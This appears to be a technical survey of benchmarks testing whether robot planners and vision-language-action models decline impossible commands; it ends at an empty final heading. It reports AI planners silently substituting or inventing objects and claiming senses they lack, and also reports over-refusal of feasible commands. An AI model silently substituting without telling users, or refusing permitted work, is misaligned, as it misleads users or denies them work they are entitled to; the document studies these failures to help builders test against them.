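A tester who knows that a command is infeasible can catch these plans without a better way of detecting invented objects, because any goal that would make the robot move is wrong, whichever objects it names. The tester can then record whether the goal used an invented object or a substitute, since the two need different remedies.

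Tests should also count refusals and empty plans separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model in the study that refused in words, and it did so inconsistently. When told to pick up a phone in a scene with a stereo and a bin, it returned an empty goal with a note explaining that no phone was on the list. The other models at best returned only an empty goal, which planning software can wrongly treat as a finished task.

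The output format probably discouraged explanations. Li and colleagues' BEHAVIOR prompt requires only structured data, without notes. According to *Goal Interpretation*, the benchmark's documentation page, the scoring program tries to parse each answer as structured data and counts format errors. A plain sentence such as "I cannot fulfill this request", which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote when asked to turn on a missing light, would presumably count as a format error. This helps explain why the models seldom gave reasons, but not why they wrote goals about unrelated objects, since they could have left the goal empty without breaking the format.

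The low rates for a single missing object call for more caution. Chakraborty and colleagues treat every object in the reference goal as critical, but they observe that removing a peripheral one had less effect. If the command is to turn on the light, take a book and read it, the robot can still fetch the book when the light is missing. Even with nothing removed, the models' goals often differed from the VirtualHome reference goals. The best of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 42.7%. Some of the goals that *HEAL* counts as failures to refuse may therefore have been reasonable attempts at the part of the task that was still possible. In such cases, the planner should carry out that part only if it makes sense alone, and should tell the user what it left out.

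A builder who copies this test should have a person check whether the task is still possible after each deletion. The refusal rates in *HEAL* cover only the prompts with missing objects, so a planner that returned an empty goal for every command would reach 100% in both columns of the table. The builder therefore also has to score the original prompts for false refusals.

### From written goals to a robot

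*HEAL* stops once the model has written the goal. No simulator or robot carried it out, so the study doesn't show how often an invented dishwasher would have led a robot to try to operate an appliance that wasn't there, or how often the next piece of software would have rejected the name. That software is more likely to accept a substitute such as the shower, because the shower exists and can be turned on.

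The next stage, which turns goals into actions, could also make matters worse. *Structured Self-Consistency* prints a prompt for this stage with the rule "Output should not be empty!", which leaves the model no way to decline an impossible goal. A tester has to run the whole pipeline on the infeasible commands to find out what the robot would do.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current planner would do. The 338 commands in VirtualHome also cover only 26 kinds of task. Telling a model which objects it had invented and asking it to revise its plan reduced the errors, but many remained in replaced scenes.

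A written list also means the planner doesn't have to recognise objects in an image. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small test with images, using three models that read both pictures and text. They tested only distractors, because removing an object from a picture would have meant changing the simulated room. Gemma-3-12B mentioned 36.7% of the distractors with only the image, 33.0% with only the list and 24.1% with both. The other two models also mentioned the most with only the image and the fewest with both. For a robot that already produces a list of objects, these results support giving the planner the camera image too, at least for ignoring things that are not there.

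## Testing with photographs and recent models

A robot with a camera may not get a list of the objects around it, so its planner has to judge from the image whether the object a user asked for is there. RoboAbstention, which Yeke and colleagues published in May 2026, tests this with 1,250 photographs and 6,069 commands that a robot should not carry out as given. Each model received a photograph and a command and wrote what it would do, but no robot acted on its answer.

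### How a command gets its label

The photographs come from five robotics datasets, 250 from each, and mostly show indoor scenes with objects a robot could handle. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, first described every photograph in a fixed format. For each visible object, it gave the type, colour, state, location, size (one of five classes) and the senses that people associate with it, such as smell or hearing. It also listed some objects that were not in the photograph.

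An ordinary program then applied fixed rules to these descriptions to create the commands. For a missing object, it chose one from the list of absent objects. For a missing capability, it looked for an object associated with a sense the robot lacks, such as an orange for a robot that can't smell. For physical impossibility, it paired an object with a container from a smaller size class. The program put the results into 171 sentence templates, some of which combine contradictory requirements. It kept at most one command of each kind per photograph.

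The label therefore follows from how the program made the command, so nobody has to examine each case. "Give me the rubber duck" is a command to decline because the duck came from the list of absent objects. A builder could run the same procedure on photographs from their own robot. However, any mistake in the description carries over to the label. If Claude overlooked an object and listed it as absent, a planner that correctly offered to fetch it would lose a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also tested as a planner, and it may have had a small advantage because it could overlook the same object again and have its refusal scored as correct.

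The researchers also asked Claude to choose absent objects that would be surprising in the type of scene shown, preferably small enough to carry. This procedure would be unlikely to produce the command about the mug and the dishwasher, since a dishwasher is large, built in and normal in a kitchen. In *HEAL*, two small models reasoned that a laundry command implied a washing machine. A model has less reason to assume that there is a rubber duck on an office desk, so RoboAbstention may overstate how well planners handle ordinary missing objects.

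"Missing capability" is similarly narrow, because its rule covers only missing senses. It does not cover a robot that is too weak or too short for a task, and the rule for physical impossibility excludes objects heavier than about 10 kg.

### How often the planners declined

The table shows the share of commands on which each model abstained, meaning it withheld the requested plan. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is a planner that Google DeepMind built for robots, while the others are general models.

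| Model | Missing object (1,250 commands) | Missing capability (1,067) | Contradictory requirements (837) | Physical impossibility (50) | All commands (6,069) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 19.6% | 16.6% | 6.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 17.9% | 26.5% | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
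| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 7.2% | 28.6% | 8.0% | 18.8% |

Yeke and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the rates run from 9.2% to 39.0%. That column includes 2,865 commands that this report does not count as infeasible. Some are ambiguous or vague, some depend on the user's taste, and some ask for a result that already holds. On the 3,204 infeasible commands alone, the rates run from 13.8% for Qwen to 54.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model did better on these than on the full set, but the best still went ahead with nearly half of them.

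Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which was built for robots, abstained on fewer than a third of the missing objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model from the same company, abstained on three quarters. The two models differ in too many ways for this to show that robot training caused the difference, but it does show that a robotics model is not necessarily better at declining.

The test included only 50 physically impossible commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 13 of them (26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 40%), and GPT-5.4 declined one. The results show that the models usually accepted such commands, but 50 commands are too few to rank most of the models.

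A model may also respond differently when given the same command again. Yeke and colleagues ran 100 commands ten times on each model and found that every model's answers varied somewhat, GPT-5.4's the least and Llama 4 Maverick's the most. A builder should run each test command several times, because a planner that declines a command involving a missing dishwasher seven times out of ten will still send the robot to attempt it the other three times.

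### Model size and reasoning effort

Model size made little difference to how many commands the GPT-5.4 models abstained on. The full model abstained on 780, the smaller Mini on 864 and the smallest, Nano, on 759. Mini and the full model differed more on particular types of command. Mini abstained on 25.6% of the commands that required a missing capability, three times the full model's share, but on only 16.8% of the contradictory ones, compared with the full model's 29.0%.

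Yeke and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows how many commands it abstained on.

| Reasoning effort | All commands | Missing object | Missing capability | All infeasible commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 864 | 159 | 273 | 573 |
| Low | 899 | 118 | 436 | 740 |
| Medium | 705 | 87 | 321 | 582 |
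| High | 597 | 57 | 264 | 469 |

The researchers conclude that more reasoning reduces abstention, perhaps because it helps a model construct a plausible plan or workaround. They note that this agrees with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier text-only benchmark. For missing objects, abstention falls steadily from 159 to 57. This fits the result in *HEAL*, where Gemini 2.5 Flash invented more missing objects with thinking switched on.

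For infeasible commands as a whole, though, low reasoning effort worked better than none. Most of the gain came on commands that required a capability the robot lacked. A little reasoning may be enough for the model to detect that the robot cannot smell, for example, while more may lead it to produce a workaround. This explanation is a guess, because only one model was tested. A builder who picks a reasoning level from the overall totals could pick the wrong one for the commands their robot gets.

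### What GPT-5.4 did instead

GPT-5.4 went ahead with 5,289 commands. To find out how it handled them, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each response and sort the descriptions into groups, adding a new group whenever none fitted. In the largest group, with 964 responses, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily between several possible targets, which is mainly a problem of ambiguity. Five other groups directly concern infeasible commands.

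| Failure type | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented target | 430 | Picks up a red card beside a box, although there is no red card |
| Search and act | 287 | Scans the desk for a missing note, then picks it up |
| Tactile workaround | 188 | Squeezes an object to find out whether it is soft, without a sense of touch |
| Invented workaround | 105 | Treats a bowl as the candle and a can as a source of matches, then lights the candle |
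| Lookalike substitution | 90 | Hands over a toy apple in place of a real one |

The counts are approximate because a language model defined the groups and some of them overlap. Another 702 responses treat an uncertain object as if the model had clearly seen it, which is hard to distinguish from inventing one. Two further groups resemble the tactile workaround. In one, the robot takes an item to an "odor sensor area" that does not exist, and in the other it moves closer and listens for buzzing. Together with the tactile group, they contain 379 responses in which GPT-5.4 gave the robot a sense it did not have.

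A model may invent a target even when it has detected that the object is missing. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that the internal states of vision-language models clearly separate questions that can be answered from an image from those that cannot, yet the models often answered the unanswerable ones anyway. The study used questions rather than robot commands, but it suggests that better images will not solve the whole problem.

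The toy apple and the candle are silent substitutions, which are harder to catch in photographs than in written scenes. With a written list, software can compare the entry "toy apple" with the "apple" in the command and find the mismatch. With a photograph, a second model that checks the image for an apple could accept the toy for the same reason the planner did.

Some of the responses that count as failures may be sound plans. A robot whose gripper measures force can reasonably squeeze an object to find out whether it is soft. Some commands that the benchmark labels as contradictory may also be feasible, such as "Give me the white bowl without touching it", an example on the project page of Yeke and colleagues. The failures include 137 "indirect workarounds", such as pushing a cup with a cloth. If the user only wants to keep the gripper off the cup, the cloth solves the problem and the command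 was feasible. A builder who reuses these commands should first remove the ones that their own robot could carry out.

### What counts as declining

The default prompt encourages the models to act. It tells them to be "concise and action-oriented" and to respond with what they would do "to complete the task", and it never mentions that they may decline. On a sample of 1,000 commands, adding a policy that permits declining raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 90.8%. The default results therefore show how the models behave when a developer forgets to mention infeasible commands, which is common enough, but they do not measure the models' best performance.

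GPT-5.4 Mini was also the judge and labelled every response "Abstain" or "Act". The table shows which label the judge's instructions call for on some invented responses to "Give me the rubber duck", in a scene with a yellow sponge and no duck.

| Response | Likely label | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't see a rubber duck." | Abstain | Nothing |
| "I don't see a rubber duck. I would scan the area to locate it." | Abstain | Search |
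| "I'll scan the area, then pick up the duck and hand it to you." | Act | Search |
| "There is no duck, so I'll bring the sponge instead." | Abstain | Bring the sponge |
| "I can't see the duck clearly, but I'll pick up the yellow object and hand it to you." | Act | Bring the sponge |
| "I'll pick up the duck by the sink. Which hand should I put it in?" | Abstain | Reach for a duck that isn't there, unless it waits for an answer |

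Under the judge's instructions, a search counts as abstention if the model does not commit to the rest of the task. A model that adds "then pick up the duck" has committed to it, even though the robot would begin with the same search in either case. Similarly, a stated alternative counts as abstention, while a workaround that aims to complete the task counts as action, even though the user receives a sponge in both of the table's examples.

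Announcing a substitution is more honest than making it silently, but the robot is offering a substitute only if it waits for the user's answer. A planner that says, "There is no dishwasher, so I'll put the mug in the washing machine instead," could receive credit for abstaining, and the mug would still break. The rule about questions is similarly flawed because it counts a complete plan as an abstention if the planner also asks any clarifying question, even though a robot whose software extracts only the plan would carry it out.

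Yeke and colleagues compared the judge with people on 200 responses. Four annotators labelled each response and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with the final labels in 97.5% of cases. It found 51 of the 53 abstentions and wrongly labelled three other responses as abstentions. This is good evidence that the judge separates the two labels much as people do, but it does not show that two labels are enough. The judge also gives no credit for the right reason, so "The duck is too heavy" would score the same as "There is no duck".

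A builder can keep the photographs and commands but replace the two labels with labels for the responses that matter in use: saying the command can't be carried out, asking a question, offering a substitute, searching, making a substitution, and planning with an invented object. People should label at least a sample of the responses, considering how the robot would likely move.

### Objects outside the photograph

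A photograph shows only one view of a room, so the missing note in the example above might be in a drawer or on the floor behind the desk. A person asked to fetch it would probably look. The robot could look too, since the default prompt lists the ability to "navigate locally" alongside vision and manipulation. The benchmark labels the command as one to decline because the note is not in the picture, but that does not establish that the robot cannot fetch it.

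If all 287 of GPT-5.4's "search and act" responses came from missing-object commands and counted as correct, its rate of correct responses to these commands would rise from 10.4% to 33.4%. The actual rate is probably lower, because some of the 287 may be responses to other categories of command. Many of the plans may also be poor searches that set no limit on how long the robot looks and don't have it tell the user if it finds nothing.

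Planners also need to recognise when an image doesn't show enough to answer a question. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked vision-language models spatial questions about images in which one object sometimes hid another. It measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and recall, the share of unanswerable cases in which the model abstained. No model exceeded 55% on both. Some abstained often, frequently on questions they could have answered from the image, while others rarely abstained and missed most of the unanswerable cases. A planner with the same weakness might report that a mug is missing when it is behind the kettle.

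As with a written list, the tester should state in the prompt whether the photograph shows everything the robot can reach. If it doesn't, and the requested object is not in the photograph, the planner should report that the object is not visible and either search for it or ask where to look.

### Adding commands the robot can carry out

RoboAbstention contains only commands that a planner should decline, so its scores, like the refusal rates in *HEAL*, don't measure how often planners refuse commands they should carry out. The changed prompt that greatly improved the scores could also cause many of these false refusals.

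*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, avoids this by pairing each task that an agent should decline with a version it should complete, and scoring both. The same method would work with photographs. If the command is "Give me the rubber duck" and the photograph has no duck, the tester would add a command for an object plainly in view, or a second photograph that includes a rubber duck.

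A mixed test can still have too few infeasible commands to give a reliable result for them. For *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) collected 258 Persian commands for 230 real photographs of homes and offices. People wrote the commands and explained why some were infeasible, which should make the wording more natural than sentences from templates. Only 13 commands are infeasible, and only five of those are in the test set of 99, so one different answer would change the result for infeasible commands by 20 percentage points.

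A mixed test also needs a way to weigh different errors. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, assigns a cost to each combination of command and response. The costs for clear commands, which the robot can and may carry out, and for infeasible ones are:

| Response | Clear command | Infeasible command |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 3 |
| Ask the user | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

In a test with 50 commands of each kind, a planner that always refused would have an average cost of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for one that always tried to carry out the command and 1.0 for one that always asked. RoboAbstention would give a perfect score to both the planner that always refused and the one that always asked.

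The costs also determine when a planner should ask. If p is the probability that the command is clear, and the only other possibility is that it is infeasible, the expected costs are:

carry out = 3(1 − p)

ask = 1

refuse = 4p

Carrying out the command has the lowest expected penalty when p is above 2/3, and refusing has the lowest when p is below 1/4. In between, the robot should ask. Derner describes the penalties as statements of preference, not measurements, so a builder can change them. For example, if attempting an infeasible command could break something, a builder might raise that penalty from 3 to 9, and the robot should then act only when p is above 8/9.

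The right mix of commands for a test depends on what people ask robots. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), 50 people wrote 500 questions they might ask a robot, and 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. These were questions rather than requests for action, and many were probably unclear rather than impossible. Still, the result suggests that a test should include a substantial share of commands that the robot cannot simply carry out.

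### Models released since May 2026

The models in RoboAbstention already have successors, but the project page's results table includes none of them. The most relevant is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which replaced ER 1.6 on July 30, 2026. Google DeepMind released a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether a planner can predict that a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain.

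Google DeepMind's *Evals* page adds that the planner should not send the VLA tasks that are infeasible or unlike those it was trained on. This matters because a planner can see the right object in the photograph and still call a VLA that cannot handle it. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists payload and reach limits among the subjects of ASIMOV-Agentic, but RoboAbstention's rules cover neither.

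In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the new planner follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than ER 1.6. They give no score for judging feasibility and refer readers to a safety report for details of the new benchmark. A planner that stops when someone approaches may still write a plan that uses a dishwasher that isn't there, so neither result can replace a test with infeasible commands.

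Newer general models are much better at completing robot tasks. In *RoboFoundry* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 48.2% of 228 manipulation tasks, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5.5. That test measures success, though, and a model that is better at finding ways to complete a task could also be better at finding workarounds when it should decline.

The closest evidence on how recent models decline comes from tests that use text. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions, the Gemini models on 6.0% to 6.4%, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5% and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Removing the correct answer raised every model's measured abstention rate, but the increases were modest compared with the differences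 between models, and only two were statistically significant.

A robot planner that behaved like ChatGPT Astra did on these questions would do well on RoboAbstention but refuse most of the commands it could carry out. One that behaved like ChatGPT 5.6 Sol would rarely refuse a feasible command, but might act on one it should refuse, as with the rubber duck. Models from the same company can differ this much, so a builder who upgrades a planner should retest it on both feasible and infeasible commands.

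## Testing whether the robot's motion stops when the target is absent

The tests with written scenes and photographs end with the model's answer. On many robots, the planner passes its steps to a VLA. If the planner passes on "pick up the rubber duck" when there is no duck, the VLA is the last component that could keep the arm still. To find out whether the VLA does so, a tester has to examine the motion as well as the outcome.

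If the target is absent and the robot's arm reaches for a can of soup instead, knocks it over and keeps grasping until time runs out, the robot has failed the task without refusing it.

### Eight VLAs and 1,413 conflicting commands

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (September 2026) uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and other household objects. The researchers left the scenes unchanged and rewrote the commands, producing 1,413 conflict cases. They ran eight VLAs on each case from five starting states, with and without a prompt to check the command first. They paired each run with a run of the same VLA on the original command from the same starting state.

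For the missing-object commands, the researchers replaced the object to be moved, or its destination, with something that was not in the scene. For the physically impossible commands, they used objects that were present but asked for something the arm could not do with them. The other commands had contradictory requirements or relied on a false spatial relation, such as a bowl "left of the plate" when it was on the right.

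The scene does not change, so the object from the original command is still there. If the original task was to put the soup in the basket and the new command names a rubber duck, an arm that delivers the soup has completed the original task and substituted the soup for the duck without telling the user. The table shows how often each VLA completed the original task without the prompt to check.

| Model | Original command | Missing object | Physical impossibility |
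|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 32.0% | 16.5% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 76.8% | 59.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The VLAs still completed the original task in an average of 64.3% of runs when the command named an absent object, compared with 89.8% of the matching runs with the original command. Naming an absent object reduced completion by little more than a quarter. Physically impossible commands had a larger effect, but the VLAs still completed the original task in 46.6% of those runs. Contradictory commands hardly affected π0.5, which completed the original task in 93.8% of runs, compared with 95.0% when the command made sense.

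OpenVLA has the lowest rates for infeasible commands but is also the weakest of the eight at ordinary tasks. Its low rates could mean that it declined more often or that it tried and failed.

### What the arms did when they failed

To tell these apart, the researchers compared the arm's motion in each pair of runs. *Target approach* measures how far the gripper moved towards the original object:

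target approach = greatest reduction in distance with the conflicting command / greatest reduction in distance with the original command

If the gripper gets 40 cm closer to the soup when the command names the soup and 30 cm closer when it names the duck, target approach is 75%. The score cannot exceed 100%.

*Trajectory similarity* compares the paths. A program matches points on the two paths, allowing for differences in speed, and calculates the average distance d between them:

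trajectory similarity = exp(−d / 10 cm)

Identical paths score 100%, those 5 cm apart on average score 61%, and those 10 cm apart score 37%. The researchers calculated the score for the whole run and for the first 20 actions alone.

*Reduced movement* is the percentage by which the arm's movement commands shrink on average, leaving out the opening and closing of the gripper. An arm that holds still scores 100%, and one that moves as much as usual scores 0%.

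If a VLA refused, its target approach would be near 0% and its reduced movement near 100%. When the target was missing, target approach ranged from 88.1% for OpenVLA to 94.7% for VLA-JEPA, and reduced movement ranged from 4.8% for OpenVLA-OFT to 27.5% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA completed the original task in only a third of these runs, yet its gripper moved almost as far towards the original object as it did under an ordinary command.

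The researchers then looked at failures on tasks the same VLA had completed with the original command, which excludes tasks it could not do anyway. Across the four kinds of conflict, average target approach ranged from 58.6% to 74.1%, and movement fell by only 13.3% to 37.0%. They call this pattern *failed persistence*, in which the robot keeps pursuing the original task but does not complete it.

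The runs behind these averages varied widely. In a quarter of each model's failures, target approach was about 90% or higher, so the gripper came nearly as close to the object as usual. In other failures, the arm may have abandoned the task, and the researchers do not count every failure as persistence.

None of these measures is enough alone. On a small table, an arm that moves towards a different object will often get closer to the original one too. An arm that misses its grasp and then hovers until the time limit will show reduced movement, even though it never declined the command. Similarity over the first 20 actions can also be misleadingly high, because both paths start at the same point. If the arm normally travels 10 cm in a straight line during those actions, an arm that stays still will score about 61%. The failed runs averaged 65.3% to 84.5%, so the lower scores are weak evidence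 that the arm was pursuing the task. A builder who uses this measure should first calculate the score for a motionless arm.

### Prompting a VLA to check the command

The prompt in *ConflictVLA-Bench* asks the VLA to check whether the task's premises hold and not to act if they conflict. With this prompt, none of the eight models improved on all four process measures (target approach, reduced movement and two versions of trajectory similarity), and no measure improved for more than four models.

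With π0-FAST, the prompt seems at first to have worked, because completion of the original task under conflict fell by 20.8 percentage points. However, success with valid commands fell by 38.8 points. Subtracting these drops from the earlier scores gives the following:

| π0-FAST | Valid command | Conflicting command | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.54 |
| Prompt to check premises | 44.6% | 24.0% | 0.54 |

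The prompt made π0-FAST worse at both kinds of command by the same proportion. The same calculation for OpenVLA gives a ratio of about 0.29 with either prompt. A tester who used only impossible commands would have mistaken this general loss of ability for better judgement.

By contrast, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on most of RoboAbstention's commands once the prompt allowed it to decline. That model can answer in words, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs only motion has usually learned from demonstrations in which an arm moves after every command, so its training data contains few examples of staying still.

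*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested this more directly with six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models). Given an empty command, all six started moving in every run, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. Adding "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them.

The same study tried two other remedies. One was a gate that compares the first few actions for the given command with those for an empty command and holds the robot still if they are nearly the same. For five of the six checkpoints, the gate worked on inputs that contained no task. But a command that names a missing object can still change the motion, and the gate would then let the robot move. The other remedy was to train a VLA to hold still when the input contained no task. The retrained model never completed a task on such inputs, but it did not reliably stay still, and it still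 started moving when the command was infeasible.

### Removing the object instead of changing the command

An ordinary command can be impossible to carry out because the object is missing, as when a user asks for a dishwasher in a home without one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *LIBERO-PRO* by removing the bottle of salad dressing but keeping the command "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The arm reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

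When the researchers put a can of alphabet soup where the bottle had been, the arm grasped the soup. When they restored the bottle and replaced the command with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as it had for the original command. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how often such errors happen. They suggest that reaching for a familiar place can lead the arm either to grasp nothing or to take a different object without signaling the substitution, depending on what is there.

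In a related test, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another one on the table and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs closed it almost exclusively where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 runs. The requested object was still in view, so the VLAs could have corrected their course toward it, which they could not do if it were missing.

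*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a soft robot that feeds people. When the researchers replaced the marshmallows on the plate with an orange, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 stopped partway through the task without picking it up. The researchers conclude that the command guided the models. However, both models started moving even though the marshmallows were absent, and they may have stopped because the orange looked unfamiliar. Repeating the test with a command to pick up the orange would help distinguish these explanations.

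### Why the command has so little effect

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in the same scene, so the image is enough to predict the command. They express the consequence as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the command ℓ reveals about the action a once the model has the image v. The right side is how uncertain the command remains given that image. If every training image of salad dressing comes with the command to put it in the basket, the right side is zero, so the left side must be too. The model can then imitate the demonstrations without using the command.

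Lian and colleagues tested this by training a VLA on images alone. On LIBERO Object, where each scene has its own task, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a model trained with commands. On LIBERO Goal, where several tasks share a scene, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4%.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took VLAs trained with commands and tested them without any. The table shows their success rates on the same two groups of tasks.

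| Model | Object, with command | Object, no command | Goal, with command | Goal, no command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |

These results therefore don't show that VLAs in general ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT can work without commands when the scene suggests a single task, while π0 depends on them much more. A home robot that works in a kitchen with dozens of possible tasks may rely on commands more than these tests suggest. But if its developer trains it on a few tasks in the owner's kitchen, the training data will have the same weakness as LIBERO Object.

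A VLA can also respond to the command in the wrong way. When Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the location for the scene's usual task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 used the requested object's name to recall a location, and went to where that object had stood during training. Such a model would pass a test of whether changing the command changes the motion, but could still try to grasp an object that is gone.

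An object's name in a command may matter little if the object was never in the training scenes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, replaced nouns in commands with the names of objects absent from every scene. In GR00T N1.7, this affected the calculation of the action about as much as using a synonym did. They used recorded data and did not run the robot, but the result is consistent with GR00T N1.7 completing the original task in 78.5% of the missing-object runs above.

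Even an explicit prohibition may have no effect. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, put "do not" in front of the command. π0.5 still completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary command.

Giving the command more influence can help, but it does not guarantee that the arm stays still. In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave VLAs commands such as "pick up the white bowl" when the only bowl was black. All three models completed the original task in at least 90% of these runs. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal weighting to favour the words of the command. On LIBERO Goal, π0's completion rate for commands with a wrong attribute fell from 90.2% to 46.4%, with almost no loss on valid commands. The rate for π0.5 fell only from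 93.8% to 90.2%.

When the researchers tried the adjustment with π0 on a real arm, conflicting commands led the arm to hover or close its gripper on nothing. They call these outcomes "deserved failures" and take them as evidence that the model detected the conflict. An empty grasp is safer than delivering the wrong object, but the arm is still trying to pick something up, which looks more like failing to carry out the command than refusing it.

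### What a planner should do before and after calling a VLA

A planner cannot rely on a VLA to reject an infeasible step, so it has to check that the step is feasible before calling the VLA. Once the VLA starts, the arm will probably move. A builder could instead use a VLA trained to detect false premises and respond to them, like the one Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues describe in *Do What?*, but the models in these tests cannot output such a response.

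The planner also has to check the result, even if its plan was correct. If it instructs the VLA to fetch the salad dressing, which is in a cupboard, the VLA may deliver the soup from the table instead. Checking the plan's text would not catch this substitution, since the plan names the right object, and neither would a signal that the gripper has closed on something. The planner needs a new image or another sensor reading that identifies the object in the gripper, preferably before the arm carries it to the user. If the object is wrong, the planner should report that to the user instead of recording the step as complete.

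A builder can test a particular VLA by running tasks it performs reliably under three conditions: with the original scene and command, with the object removed, and with the object present but a command that names something absent. Removing the object shows whether the robot grasps at empty space, and changing the command shows whether it silently picks up another object instead. The builder should record whether the arm moves, where the gripper first closes and what it picks up. In some of the scenes, the VLA should have learned several tasks, since testing with one task per scene could make it seem less responsive to commands than it will be in use.

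## Prompts and feedback that lead a planner to report infeasibility

A planner may go ahead with an infeasible command because its prompt does not include the option to decline, as with the default prompt in RoboAbstention. Adding that option takes a builder minutes, but the builder then has to check that the planner has not also started to refuse commands it could carry out.

### Telling the planner that it may decline

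Yeke and colleagues tried three additions to the default prompt on 1,000 of their commands, all of which a robot should decline or question. One addition is a written policy that permits abstention as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and lists eight conditions for it, such as when the requested object is not visible or the command requires a sense such as smell. The policy also requires a short reason and, where useful, a clarifying question. It ends with an instruction to act when the command is clear, feasible and consistent with the image.

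Another addition has nine worked examples instead of the list, each with a command, a scene description and a good answer. In one, the command is to pick up a red mug, but the table has none, and the good answer is that the robot cannot do it because it sees no red mug. Eight of the examples end in a refusal or a question, and in the other the robot picks up a blue sponge beside the sink. The last addition combines the policy with the examples and includes a warning not to invent missing objects.

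| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Written policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The policy alone produced nearly all of the improvement. For GPT-5.4 Mini, adding the examples to the policy changed the result by three commands in 1,000, which could easily be chance because the models' answers vary from run to run. A builder who wants a short prompt can start with the policy.

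The experiment does not show how much the examples help by themselves, because the prompt with examples also gives the planner permission to abstain. That permission may explain much of the gain in all three cases. Testing a prompt that adds only the permission would separate the two effects.

The results also varied by kind of command. When the eight kinds are weighted equally, GPT-5.4 Mini's average abstention rate rose from about 12% to 82% with the policy, 71% with the examples and 83% with both. These averages are lower than the overall rates in the table, so the model did worse on some of the rarer kinds. With the policy, its rates for most kinds ranged from 50% to 97%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 averaged between 92% and 95% with each of the three additions. With both the policy and the examples, it abstained on 99% of contradictory commands and all physically impossible ones, although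 a sample of 1,000 commands with the benchmark's usual mix would include only about eight that are physically impossible.

A robot in a home may do less well with these prompts than the models did in the test. The conditions and examples match the benchmark's categories one for one, but users will give infeasible commands that nobody listed, such as lifting a box that is too heavy. The builder should therefore base the conditions on the robot's own limits, including its payload and reach. The judge also counted some responses as abstention when the planner searched or announced a substitute, so the percentages overstate how often planners reported that a command was infeasible.

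Prompts like these suit planners that can answer in words, but not vision-language-action models (VLAs), which kept moving even when prompted to check the command first.

### Telling the planner that its answer was wrong

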